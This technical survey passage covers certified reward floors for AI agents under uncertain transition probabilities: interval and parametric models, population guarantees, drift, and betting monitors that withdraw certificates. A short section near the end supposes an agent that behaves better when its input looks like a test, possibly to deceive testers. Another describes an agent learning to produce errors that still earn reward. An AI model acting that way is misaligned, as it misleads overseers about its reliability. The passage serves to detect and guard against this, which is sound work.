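De Cooman and colleagues used their law to prove an ergodic theorem, which links the average along one run to expected values. Their theorem bounds the average by the limits for a distant moment. For the system with maintenance, it guarantees only that the long-run share of time spent Available is at least 0. The certificate with $g=1/2$ and biases of 1/2 for Available and 0 for Maintenance guarantees a share of at least 1/2 in almost every run. De Bock and T'Joens (2021), in *Average Behaviour of Imprecise Markov Chains*, prove a more general ergodic theorem with tighter bounds and weaker conditions, which applies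 to six kinds of imprecise Markov chain.

A real run is finite, so the engineer also needs to know how likely it is to fall short. If the score never changes by more than $B$ in one step, a lemma by De Cooman and colleagues implies that

$$\Pr\Big(\frac{M_n}{n}\le-\varepsilon\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{4B^2}\Big)$$

for $\varepsilon$ below $B$. In the running example $B$ is about 2.63, from a direct move from Working to Broken. Consider a run that starts in Working and ends with an average more than 0.05 below the gain. The bound on its probability is 0.40 after 10,000 steps and about one in 8,500 after 100,000. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result for sums of this kind, gives a much better figure of 0.4 percent for 10,000 steps.

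These guarantees for single runs do not extend to cases where the gain differs between states. The agent in Setup has an expected long-run average reward of at least 0.74, but each run's long-run average is either 0.9 or 0.5, and in the worst case 40 percent of runs end up at 0.5. A company that deploys only one such agent can rely only on a long-run average of at least 0.5.

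## When several transitions share an unknown cause

The floor of 0.605 on the three-state agent's gain assumes that each row of transition probabilities can vary independently. In a real system, one unknown quantity often sets many rows at once. Surface friction affects every movement a robot makes, and the error rate of an outside service affects every state in which an agent calls it. Ignoring such a link leaves the floor valid but can make it much lower than necessary.

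### One friction coefficient, two states

Suppose a robot has to slide a crate across a floor and then climb a ramp made of the same material. Good grip helps with the climb and hinders the slide. The climb succeeds with probability $p$ and the slide with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is an unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot completes both tasks with probability

$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.09 at either end of the range and reaches its highest value, 0.25, at $p=0.5$.

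An interval model gives each of the two states its own range from 0.1 to 0.9. The success probability can then range from 0.01, when both values are 0.1, to 0.81, when both are 0.9. Either extreme requires a material that is slippery under the crate and rough under the robot, or the reverse. If the grip can change between the two tasks, for example because someone spills water, the wider range is correct. To claim the floor of 0.09, the engineer has to argue that the same $p$ applies to both tasks.

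Some links don't affect the floor. If the three-state agent is always three times as likely to break from Recovering as from Working, the highest allowed values, 0.15 and 0.05, can still occur together. The worst case is therefore unchanged, and only the upper bound on the gain falls.

A link between rows raises the lowest gain when the shared cause makes one row better as it makes another worse. Suppose a watchdog program restarts the agent when it appears stuck. A more sensitive watchdog restarts a Broken agent sooner but interrupts a Working one more often. Its unknown sensitivity $x$ ranges from 0 to 1. As $x$ rises, the Working row moves steadily from its best allowed values to its worst, while the probability of a restart from Broken rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The lowest gain occurs at $x=1$ and is 0.693, compared with 0.605 without the link.

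### Why the exact bound is hard to compute

When rows are linked, a program can no longer find the worst row one state at a time, because the value of $p$ that is worst in one state may be the best in another. If there is only one unknown, the engineer can divide its range into pieces and use an ordinary interval model for each. For the robot, dividing the range of $p$ into eight pieces of width 0.1 gives bounds of 0.08 and 0.30, and eighty pieces give 0.089 and 0.255. The bounds are valid for any number of pieces, since the pieces together cover every possible $p$. But ten unknowns with eight pieces each would require about a billion models.

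No known method avoids this kind of growth in general. To see why, imagine a chain that picks one of $n$ unknown probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ at random and then needs one event of probability $p_i$ and another of probability $1-p_i$. It succeeds with probability

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i),$$

which is zero only if every $p_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. Now add links between the unknowns, such as $p_1+p_2+(1-p_3)\ge 1$. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this constraint means "the first statement is true, or the second is true, or the third is false". The lowest success probability is zero exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies all such constraints. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

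The agent in this construction has no choices to make, so even checking a finished policy can be hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) cites the general result for uncertainty sets described by linear constraints. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can approximate the worst value in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of digits required.

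The result comes from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), who also classified which policies an agent needs. Suilen and colleagues summarize these findings for discounted reward. A set of models is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its models. The complexity is for evaluating a given policy.

| Links between rows | Convex set | Non-convex set |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stationary policy without randomness; polynomial time | Stationary policy without randomness; NP-hard |
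| Only between actions in the same state | Stationary policy, possibly randomized; polynomial time | Policy with memory and randomness; NP-hard |
| Between states | Policy with memory and randomness; NP-hard | Policy with memory and randomness; NP-hard |

Interval MDPs belong in the top left cell. Non-convex sets are difficult even without links because finding the worst row in a single state can be hard, although a short list of allowed rows is easy to handle. Memory helps when rows are linked because the agent can use what it sees in one state to learn about the others.

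### Parametric models

In a parametric model, each transition probability is a known formula in a few unknown parameters. *Robust Parameter Learning* gives the example of a Mars rover that receives its controller's commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command gets through is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where the known weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ depend on the rover's position, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels.

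The method first estimates an interval for each transition in the usual way, then keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data give

$$0.60\le 0.8\,\theta_1+0.2\,\theta_2\le 0.70,\qquad 0.30\le 0.2\,\theta_1+0.8\,\theta_2\le 0.40$$

at two positions that the rover visits often. Adding the inequalities shows that $\theta_1+\theta_2$ lies between 0.90 and 1.10. At a third position with weights of one half each, the probability therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If the rover has rarely been there, its own data might only have given a range of 0.25 to 0.75. The narrower range needs no further allowance for error, because it is correct whenever the original intervals are.

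If several transitions have exactly the same formula, the engineer can also pool their observations. For example, if four states call the same service and each has 1,000 observations, pooling gives 4,000 observations of a single error rate and makes its interval about half as wide. The engineer also divides the permitted error among fewer intervals, so each can be narrower.

The remaining set of models still has links between states, so the exact worst case is hard to compute. *Robust Parameter Learning* replaces this set with larger ones in which the rows are independent, and offers several versions that trade tightness for speed. All of them give valid floors. These larger sets keep the narrower ranges but drop the links. They would not help the robot with the crate, since each of its two rows can still take any value from 0.1 to 0.9.

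Sometimes no parameter values satisfy all the intervals. If the formulas are right, this happens only when at least one interval misses its true value, which has probability at most $\delta$. An empty set of parameter values is therefore a sign that the formulas may be wrong.

*Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) treats a special kind of link that permits an exact calculation. Each row is a known mixture of a few unknown rows, called factors, which may vary independently of each other. In a medical model, for instance, the factors might describe how a few underlying conditions develop, and each patient state would combine them in known proportions. Let $u_j(s)$ be the weight of factor $j$ in state $s$ under the agent's policy, and $W_i$ the set of allowed rows for factor $i$. The worst discounted value after a move drawn from factor $i$ is

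$$b_i=\min_{w\in W_i}\sum_s w(s)\Big(r(s)+\gamma\sum_j u_j(s)\,b_j\Big).$$

This is a small decision problem for nature with one state per factor, which value iteration can solve.

The method requires a reward that depends only on the present state and action. Grand-Clément proves that if the reward can also depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with a single factor. With one factor, every state has the same unknown row $w$, and the expected reward per step contains the terms $w(s)\,w(s')\,r(s,s')$. The unknown row is multiplied by itself, as $p$ was in the robot example. His proof shows that minimizing such an expression can be as hard as finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network.

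### Lists of candidate environments

If an engineer can list the possible environments, such as three floor materials or the five versions of a service still in use, checking a finished policy is easy. A program computes the reward in each environment separately, which preserves the links between transitions, and takes the lowest. If $p$ for the robot's floor could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, the success probabilities are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.21, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.16.

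Finding the best policy for such a list is much harder. Raskin and Sankur showed in 2014 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard for just two fully known environments, and that the best policy overall may need unlimited memory. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) extends the approach to agents that cannot observe the whole state. It treats the identity of the environment as a hidden part of the state and lets nature choose the initial probability of each environment.

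The floor holds only if the list of materials is complete. If the robot encounters an unlisted material with $p=0.05$, its success probability is 0.0475, and the calculation would not reveal the problem.

### Product-form intervals

When an engineer divides a continuous system into a grid of regions, the probabilities in one row of the transition matrix are often linked. If random disturbances affect each dimension independently, the probability of landing in a region is the product of one probability per dimension. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, put intervals on these factors instead of on the product.

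For example, a system might land in one of four regions in a two-by-two grid. It lands on the left with probability 0.4 to 0.6 and, independently, at the bottom with probability 0.4 to 0.6, so each region has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. These four intervals alone allow the total probability of two diagonally opposite regions to be anything from 0.32 to 0.68. Keeping each region's probability as the product of its column and row probabilities limits that total to between 0.48 and 0.52.

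The algorithm of Mathiesen and colleagues breaks the search for the worst row into small linear problems. Solving for one dimension after the other would give a range of 0.40 to 0.60 in this example, because the vertical probability could then depend on the horizontal result. This is wider than the exact range but much narrower than the range from ordinary intervals.

The product form also saves memory. With six dimensions and ten divisions in each, a row of ordinary intervals has a million entries, while the product form needs 60. On test systems with six and seven dimensions, earlier methods gave only trivial bounds, but the new method found policies that reach a goal and avoid obstacles with a guaranteed probability above 0.95.

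Different rows remain independent in this model, so it cannot represent an unknown friction coefficient that affects the whole grid. It also requires independent disturbances in each dimension, or a known mixture of several such cases.

### Long-run average reward with linked rows

An agent that keeps learning can exploit a link between transitions, as in the earlier example of an agent that doesn't know which of two actions is right. If one of two routes for its requests works with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, the agent can learn which is better and eventually average 0.8. Independent intervals of 0.2 to 0.8 for both routes guarantee an average of only 0.2.

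Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, turn this observation into a general theorem. Nature picks one model from an arbitrary set $\mathcal P$ and keeps it permanently, while the agent may use its whole history. Let $g^*(P)$ be the best gain available to an agent that knows the model $P$. If some learning method approaches $g^*(P)$ in every allowed model, the highest average reward that any agent can guarantee is

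$$\inf_{P\in\mathcal P} g^*(P),$$

and that learning method achieves it. Not knowing the model therefore costs nothing in the long run.

Such a method exists if every allowed model is weakly communicating, so that no early mistake is permanent. Wang and Si give a three-state example of what can go wrong otherwise. From the first state, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that knew the model would earn 1 in either case, but one that doesn't can guarantee only one half, because it gets a single attempt.

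Over a limited period, an agent that keeps exploring still typically falls short of the guaranteed total by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and Si construct a policy whose total shortfall stays bounded. It starts with the best policy for the least favourable model and runs a statistical test alongside it. If the test rejects that model, it switches to a learning method for the rest of the current stage. The stages grow longer and false alarms become rarer. The bound on the shortfall is of the same order as the range of the bias.

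The theorem identifies the guaranteed average but gives no fast way to compute it, since that still requires minimizing $g^*(P)$ over the whole set. It also doesn't apply to an agent whose policy no longer changes. If there are one or two unknowns for such an agent, the engineer can divide their ranges into pieces, compute a gain and bias certificate for each piece, and take the lowest gain. For the agent with the watchdog, ten pieces give a floor of 0.688, close to the exact value of 0.693.

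### A new environment from the same population

The guarantees so far hold in every allowed environment. Another kind concerns a new environment drawn at random from a population, such as a company's warehouses or the weather on different days. If $p$ is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 across the warehouses, the robot's worst-case success probability is 0.09, but it is at least 0.16 in the three quarters of warehouses where $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

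In practice, nobody knows the distribution of environments, so the engineer has to estimate it from a sample. If $J(E)$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $E$, the result has the form

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big(\Pr_E\big(J(E)\ge c\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits the share of environments in which the reward falls below $c$.

Suppose the policy is fixed in advance and the engineer knows its exact reward in each of $N$ sampled environments. Let $c$ be the lowest of these rewards. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the environments in the population gave a reward below $c$, the probability that all $N$ samples missed them would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $N=300$, the engineer can be 99 percent confident that at most about 1.5 percent of the population gives a reward below $c$.

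Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, also use the same samples to choose the policy. They draw 200 environments, whose transition probabilities they know exactly, and search for the policy with the best worst-case result among them. This policy may suit those 200 environments better than new ones, so the bound on $\varepsilon$ has to be larger. The bound depends on how many of the samples would each change the answer if removed.

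In the largest model that Rickard and colleagues' search could solve, a drone must reach a goal in uncertain wind. In one version, the policy reached the goal with probability at least 0.195 in every sampled environment. With 99.999 percent confidence, the probability would be lower in at most 24.5 percent of new environments, and in tests it was lower in 7.7 percent. An interval model built from the same samples guaranteed a probability of only 0.065. Rickard and colleagues explain that the interval model allows the wind to push the drone into obstacles on both the left and the right, although wind that does one is unlikely to do the other. Across three versions of the wind, keeping the links between transitions raised the guaranteed probability by a factor of three to nine. The search took up to about 26 hours, compared with four minutes or less for the interval model. On models of a consensus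 protocol, the two methods gave the same bounds whenever both finished.

The exact transition probabilities of a real environment are rarely known, so Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, learn an interval model of each sampled environment from recorded runs. In most of their tests, they used 300 environments to train a policy and another 300 to certify it. For each environment, they recorded up to a million runs and computed a lower bound on the policy's performance that holds with 99.99 percent confidence.

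The chance that all 300 floors are correct is guaranteed to be only about 97 percent, too low for an overall confidence of 99 percent. Schnitzer and colleagues solve this by allowing a few floors to be wrong and raising $\varepsilon$ to compensate. For a drone, they certified a success probability of at least 0.71 in all but 2.7 percent of environments. The true lowest probability among the 300 was 0.711, and only 0.3 percent of 1,000 new environments fell below 0.71. In a betting game, they certified an expected reward of 30.65 with the same 2.7 percent limit. The intervals here cover only sampling error within one environment, which shrinks with more runs, so treating their rows as independent has little downside.

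The engineer can also discard the lowest floors. Discarding five raises $c$ to the sixth-lowest floor and $\varepsilon$ to 5.2 percent, while discarding ten raises $\varepsilon$ to 7.5 percent.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, do not use a model of the environment. They run the agent repeatedly in each sampled environment and compute a lower confidence bound on its average result, using the Clopper-Pearson interval for success or failure and a Bernstein interval for rewards. They then calculate $\varepsilon$ from the number of these bounds that fall below a required level.

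In one test, a simulated agent had to cross one of two slippery bridges, with 200 environments and 1,000 runs in each. With these settings, if all 200 lower bounds met the requirement, the formula would certify with 99 percent confidence that about 93 percent of new environments meet it too, or 97.7 percent if the exact success probabilities were known. The bounds held in all the experiments, including those with simulated running robots of varying mass and size. They were also consistently tighter than bounds from interval models using the same data, and the difference grew on a larger grid. Interval models have to divide the permitted error among all the transitions, while this method needs only one bound per environment.

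Without a model, however, the result of a finite run has to be a lower bound on the result of the infinite one. This holds for discounted rewards that are never negative, or for reaching a goal, since later steps can only improve the result. It fails for the long-run average, because an agent that earns 1 per step for a thousand steps may then break permanently. An engineer can still compute a lower bound on this average from an interval model of each sampled environment. The formula for $\varepsilon$ applies to these bounds as long as each holds with the stated confidence and the environments are drawn independently.

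### What each guarantee covers

A guarantee over a population of environments accounts for all dependencies between transitions, even if nobody specifies them, because each sample is a complete environment. It also covers unobserved environments from the same population. A worst-case bound from one warehouse's log covers only that warehouse, unless the engineer can show that the intervals also contain the other warehouses' transition probabilities.

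But the population guarantee gives no lower bound on reward in the remaining share of environments. If that share is 2.7 percent and a company deploys the agent in 100 independently drawn environments, the chance that at least one falls below the certified level is about 94 percent. The guarantee also assumes environments are drawn at random, so it does not protect against a customer who selects the most difficult site or an attacker who creates one. A worst-case bound covers any such choice within the intervals. Under the history-dependent reading, it even covers an environment that changes in response to the agent during a run.

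## When learned systems break the model's assumptions

Under the history-dependent reading, the three-state agent's floor of 0.605 holds however the transition probabilities change within their intervals. If the agent breaks from Working with probability 0.08 on some days, the floor may not hold, even if the probability averages 0.03 over all days.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition after every possible history. The probability of the next state given the full history can lie outside an interval that contains the overall average probability.

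### Differences that the states leave out

Suppose an agent works in episodes of 100 attempts at a task. In half of all episodes each attempt fails with probability 0.01, and in the other half with probability 0.09, because one of its two servers is overloaded. The log does not record the server. An engineer who pools about 74,000 attempts finds a failure rate of 0.05, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent interval of 0.045 to 0.055. The certified upper bound on the probability of three failures in a row is then $0.055^3\approx0.00017$, but the true probability is

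$$\tfrac12\,(0.01^3+0.09^3)\approx0.00037.$$

More data of the same kind would make the error worse, because the bound would fall toward $0.05^3=0.000125$.

After the first failure, the failure probability rises above the interval. One failure makes it 90 percent likely that the agent is on the overloaded server, so the next attempt fails with probability $0.9\times0.09+0.1\times0.01=0.082$. This is already visible in the log, where about 3,700 failures are followed by another attempt in the same episode. About 300 of those attempts also fail, but at most about 200 would if the interval were right after every history.

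Tests of the Markov property make this comparison by checking whether the next outcome depends on earlier ones once the current state is known. They need a lot of data. In a log of 1,000 attempts, for example, the engineer would see about four failures that directly follow another, where the model predicts two or three. Even if the test fails, the certificate's bound still holds under the history-dependent reading as long as the failure rates after a success and after a failure both lie in the interval.

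The best repair is to record the server and make it part of the state. Adding only the previous outcome would still give too low a result, even with unlimited data. The estimates would be 0.05 for the first attempt and 0.082 after a failure, which gives $0.05\times0.082^2\approx0.00034$, but the probability rises to 0.089 after two failures. Without a record of the server, the engineer can widen the interval to 0.01–0.09, which gives a bound of 0.00073, about twice the true value.

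Attempts from the same episode also carry less information than independent ones. If the log consisted of 74 episodes of 1,000 attempts each, the pooled rate would depend mainly on how many episodes had the overloaded server. The interval of plus or minus 0.005 would then miss the true average about 30 percent of the time instead of at most 5 percent. Comparing episodes makes the problem obvious, since their failure rates cluster around 0.01 and 0.09. The engineer can restore the guarantee by treating each episode's average as one observation, but with only 74 observations, the interval widens to about plus or minus 0.16.

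A hidden difference does less damage to the long-run average reward of a whole fleet of agents. Let $\pi(s)$ be the share of time that the fleet spends in state $s$, and $\bar P(s,s')$ the share of its steps from $s$ that lead to $s'$. In the long run, the moves into a state must account for all the time spent there:

$$\pi(s')=\sum_s\pi(s)\,\bar P(s,s').$$

This equation holds even if the states are incomplete. A chain built from the pooled rows therefore gives the fleet's true average, provided the chain has only one long-run distribution and the fleet has the same mix of servers as the log.

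Single agents can still fall short of the earlier guarantee for single runs. Suppose each agent stays on one server permanently. Half of the agents break with probability 0.01 per step and the rest with probability 0.09, and all restart with probability 0.3. The first group then spends 97 percent of its time Working, and the second group 77 percent. The pooled model gives 87 percent for every agent, so the guarantee fails for the second group.

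### Models with a hidden part

If nobody can observe the server, the model can include it as a hidden part of the state, as with the earlier lists of candidate environments. Suppose the engineer knows the two failure probabilities and can show that between 40 and 60 percent of episodes use the overloaded server. The highest probability of three failures in a row is then

$$0.6\times0.09^3+0.4\times0.01^3\approx0.00044,$$

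which is valid and much closer to the truth than 0.00073.

The robust partially observable MDP (robust POMDP) is a more general model in which the hidden state can change during a run, the agent receives only observations of it, and the transition probabilities lie in sets. For a fixed policy with finite memory, an engineer can compute a floor as before, on a chain whose states combine the hidden state with the agent's memory. Finding the best policy is much harder. Suilen and colleagues note in a 2024 survey that no algorithm can do this in general over an unlimited period, even when the probabilities are known. Existing methods use convex optimization, recurrent neural networks or robust versions of value iteration.

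Whether the unknown probabilities are fixed or changing also matters more when the agent cannot see the full state. In rectangular models, the two cases give the same value when the agent sees the full state, but they can give different values when it doesn't. The agent then has to infer the hidden state from past observations, and what those observations mean depends on the probabilities nature used at the time. According to the survey, the two cases still agree for discounted reward if nature has no memory.

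### Probabilities that drift

In the running example, the probability of a restart from Broken lies between 0.20 and 0.40. If a software update lowers it to 0.15, the worst-case average reward falls from 0.605 to 0.557. The size of this fall follows from the bias, which is about 3.02 higher in Working than in Broken. Each step in Broken can now reduce total reward by up to $0.05\times3.02\approx0.151$ compared with the certificate. In the new worst case the agent spends 31.4 percent of its time in Broken, and $0.314\times0.151\approx0.047$, which matches the fall apart from rounding.

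*Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* limits such losses without a new calculation of the worst case. Suppose that the drift changes the upper probability of any event at the next step by at most $D$, and that changing the current state alters it by at most $\rho<1$. The bounds for the distant future then move by at most

$$\frac{D}{1-\rho}.$$

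Here $D=0.05$ and $\rho=0.75$, so the floor can fall by at most 0.20. This is about four times the actual loss.

If the engineer knows how fast a probability can drift, the certificate can have an expiry date. For example, if the restart probability is at least 0.25 today and cannot fall by more than 0.001 a day, the lower bound of 0.20 holds for at least 50 days. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) uses a similar quantity, a "variation budget", which is the total change in the transition probabilities over a period. However, the limit on drift has to come from knowledge of the system, because past data cannot rule out a sudden change tomorrow.

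Some environments switch among a few regimes, such as normal and peak load. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that the switches follow a Markov chain. It proves that, for a fixed policy, a standard learning method converges to a value that accounts for the switching. This value describes performance across the regimes, so it can be much higher than the agent's reward during a long stay in the worst one.

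### Intervals that follow the data

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, proposed intervals that can move when new data contradict them. Each interval has a strength $n$, which works like a number of earlier observations. After $N$ new steps from a state, of which $k$ made the transition, the interval from $l$ to $u$ becomes

$$l'=\frac{n\,l+k}{n+N},\qquad u'=\frac{n\,u+k}{n+N}.$$

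The strength is a range, such as 5 to 10. The method uses the higher value when the new frequencies agree with the old intervals and the lower value when they conflict, so surprising data have more influence.

The strength normally grows with every observation, so an old interval changes slowly. Suppose the estimate for a restart is 0.30 with a strength of 10,000, and the true probability drops to 0.15. If 15 of the next 100 steps lead to a restart, the estimate falls only to 0.2985. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength. With a cap of 100, the same data lower the estimate to 0.225, and another 100 such steps lower it to about 0.19. A low cap helps the method adapt quickly but makes the estimates noisier when nothing has changed.

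Suilen and colleagues' main test of a changing environment was a chain of 30 states. One action moved the agent forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start, while another did the same with the probabilities reversed. After a number of runs between 100 and 100,000, they swapped the probabilities, so the best action became the worst. Only the interval updating found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with lower caps. Point estimates and intervals from UCRL2, an established learning algorithm, did not recover. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the guarantees of those intervals "lose all meaning" after such a change.

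Another test of the same kind used a betting game whose chance of winning changed from 0.8 to 0.2. The agents also had to keep trying actions that looked poor, especially in the chain, to collect the data that showed the change. The method assumes that the same transitions are possible before and after the change, so it does not handle a new kind of failure.

These experiments show that the policy adapts, but the intervals do not support a certificate. Suppose a restart interval of 0.20 to 0.40 has a strength of 10, and 30 of 100 new steps lead to a restart. The updated interval runs from 0.291 to 0.309, whereas the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data runs from 0.21 to 0.40. The updated interval's width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but the sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, so with enough data the interval will usually miss the true probability.

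Later work has used interval models learned from data to monitor running systems. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves that monitors built this way converge to an ideal one. In its experiments, these monitors were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives, especially those that used no model. Kurečka and colleagues instead monitor the model itself and raise an alarm when the data contradict it.

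### Monitors that withdraw a certificate

A monitor of this kind checks each new transition against the intervals. It should rarely raise a false alarm, even over an unlimited run. Kurečka and colleagues achieve this with bets, as in the confidence sequences described earlier. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, chooses a payoff $e(s')$ for every possible next state. The bet is fair if

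$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e(s')\le1\quad\text{for every allowed row }p.$$

The monitor multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the state that occurs, and raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. As long as the true probabilities stay in the intervals, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is at most $\alpha$, whether or not the process is Markov. Kurečka and colleagues prove that no valid monitor for such models can do better than a suitable betting monitor.

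Suppose the restart probability has fallen from within 0.20–0.40 to 0.15. In Broken, a good bet pays 0.75 for a restart and 1.0625 for staying Broken. This is fair because the expected payoff is exactly 1 if the restart probability is 0.20, and less if it is higher. At 0.15, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.15\ln0.75+0.85\ln1.0625\approx0.0084$$

per step in Broken. For $\alpha=0.05$ the wealth has to reach 20, which takes about 360 such steps. If the restart probability had fallen to 0.05 instead, the best bet for that value would raise the alarm after about 32.

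The agent can fall short of its floor before the alarm. It can earn up to 0.151 less reward per step in Broken than the certificate guarantees, so over 360 steps there the shortfall can reach about 54 units. An engineer can use this calculation to decide whether a monitor is fast enough.

A monitor can also lose so much wealth before the drift begins that its alarm comes late. If the restart probability stays at 0.30 for the first 1,000 steps in Broken, the fixed bet above loses almost all its wealth, and after the fall to 0.15 it needs about 5,600 more steps to raise an alarm. One remedy is to start a new monitor every day and divide $\alpha$ among them. With 365 monitors in a year, a monitor that starts just after the change needs about 1,060 steps in Broken.

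Nobody knows the new probabilities in advance, so the monitor has to learn how to bet. Kurečka and colleagues compare several ways of doing this on an agent that walks along a line of 13 cells. In the model, a step in the intended direction succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but wind from the left raises the true probability to 0.95 for steps to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for steps to the left. The agent tries to go left 90 percent of the time.

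| What the monitor's bets use | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, as an ideal reference | About 130 |
| The agent's position before and after each step | About 350 |
| How well each outcome fits the model's prediction | About 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every transition | About 2,100 |

The second monitor is fast because it pools evidence about the wind from all the cells. The third can miss the wind entirely if the agent tries left and right equally often. The errors for the two directions then cancel, so outcomes to which the model assigns low probability occur as often as predicted overall. A long period without an alarm therefore does not prove that the intervals are right.

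Kurečka and colleagues also tested their monitors on 925 combinations of a system, a model and an error in the model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. When the model was right, false alarms stayed below 5 percent in every case. Of the runs in which the ideal reference detected an error, the general-purpose monitor missed 5.0 percent, the monitor based on prediction quality missed 15.8 percent, and the one with separate estimates missed 21.5 percent.

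After an alarm, the engineer withdraws the certificate and the system needs a safer fallback, such as a simpler backup controller or a human operator. This helps against gradual drift and repeated small failures, but not if the first deviation is already a catastrophe.

### Agents that keep learning

A change in the agent's policy can move the transition probabilities outside the intervals even if the environment stays the same. In the earlier example, a Recovering agent returned to Working with probability at least 0.4 when it retried a failed request and at least 0.8 when it asked a person for help. If the agent learns to retry every time, its chance of returning to Working can be as low as 0.4, below the certified lower bound of 0.50. If its chance of staying in Recovering rises by the same 0.1, the worst-case average reward falls from 0.605 to about 0.579.

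Such changes can occur even when the network's weights are frozen. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys agents that adapt through their context, the record of past observations they receive as input. Their behaviour can change with experience even though the function from input to action stays the same. A certificate for such an agent has to either include the relevant part of the context in the state or allow for every way the context could affect the agent's choices.

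Since the policy is under the developers' control, they can limit how far it moves. If the agent retries with probability $q$, its lowest chance of returning to Working is

$$0.4\,q+0.8\,(1-q)=0.8-0.4\,q,$$

which is at least 0.50 as long as $q\le0.75$. A program that keeps $q$ below this limit preserves the lower bound on returning to Working while the agent goes on learning. Above the limit, the developers need a new calculation before they release the new policy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes making this routine, with agents that refine a model of their environment and a simplified version for formal checking at the same time. It is a research agenda, not a finished method.

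### Environments that react

An environment can also respond to how often, or how predictably, an agent acts. Suppose a service answers 95 percent of requests from callers who send fewer than 100 an hour, and 40 percent from heavier users. If the developers test the agent only at 50 requests an hour, their interval will not contain 0.40, however many tests they run. Marzari and colleagues write in their survey that a policy "actively shapes the state distribution it encounters", so its errors may appear only after long use.

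A gradual release can expose such reactions before they affect everyone. If the success rate falls as the release expands from 1 to 10 percent of users, the environment is probably reacting to the load. The engineer can then include the recent number of requests in the state, or lower the bound to 0.40. People are harder to model, because they may take months to discover which requests get around an agent's restrictions. Logs from before the release don't contain this later behavior, so the engineer can only widen the intervals by judgement and rely on a monitor to detect reactions beyond them.

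### Behaviour in tests and in use

The log may come from tests that differ from ordinary use in a way the agent can detect. Suppose an agent breaks from Working with probability 0.02 when its input resembles a test and 0.08 otherwise. The certified range of 0.01 to 0.05 contains the first value but not the second. As with the overloaded server, there is a hidden difference between episodes, but this log contains only test episodes, so the comparison that exposed the server problem would not reveal this one.

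This can happen even if the agent has no goal of deceiving its testers. Marzari and colleagues (2026) list distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in development and in use, among the conditions under which neural policies can behave unsafely. Whether the cause is deception or distribution shift, the confidence level covers only the conditions that produced the data.

Engineers can reduce the difference by estimating the intervals from ordinary use, starting with tasks where a failure does little harm. They can also replay real requests as tests and check whether the failure rate changes when they add or remove obvious signs of a test. Once the agent is in use, a betting monitor tuned to this change would detect a failure probability of 0.08 after about 370 steps from Working. However, an agent that behaves differently only in rare, high-stakes situations might never produce that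 many relevant steps.

### A reward that misses what matters

The floor applies to the reward in the model, which may leave out things that people care about. In the running example, the agent earns 1 for each step in Working. Suppose that 10 percent of those steps produce a wrong answer, which earns nothing and does damage worth 5. The true value of a Working step is then

$$0.9\times1-0.1\times5=0.4,$$

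and the floor on the agent's true average value is $0.4\times0.605\approx0.242$.

If a wrong answer instead does damage worth 10, each Working step is worth $-0.1$, so the agent does more harm the more reliably it runs. The true value is lowest when the agent spends the most time in Working, which was the best case for the original reward. The average value can then be as low as $-0.1\times0.885\approx-0.089$. The certificate of 0.605 is still mathematically correct, and monitoring the transitions would not reveal the problem.

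The developers can check the reward by having people examine a random sample of the agent's work. If they find 20 wrong answers in 1,000, the upper end of the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval is about 3.1 percent. With damage worth 5 for each wrong answer, a Working step is worth at least 0.81 on average, and the floor becomes about 0.49. The audit's risk of error adds to the total $\delta$. The audit covers only faults that the examiners can recognise and put a value on. Its result is no longer valid after further training, because an agent that optimizes the measured reward may learn to produce errors that earn that reward.

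### Certifying advanced AI against a world model

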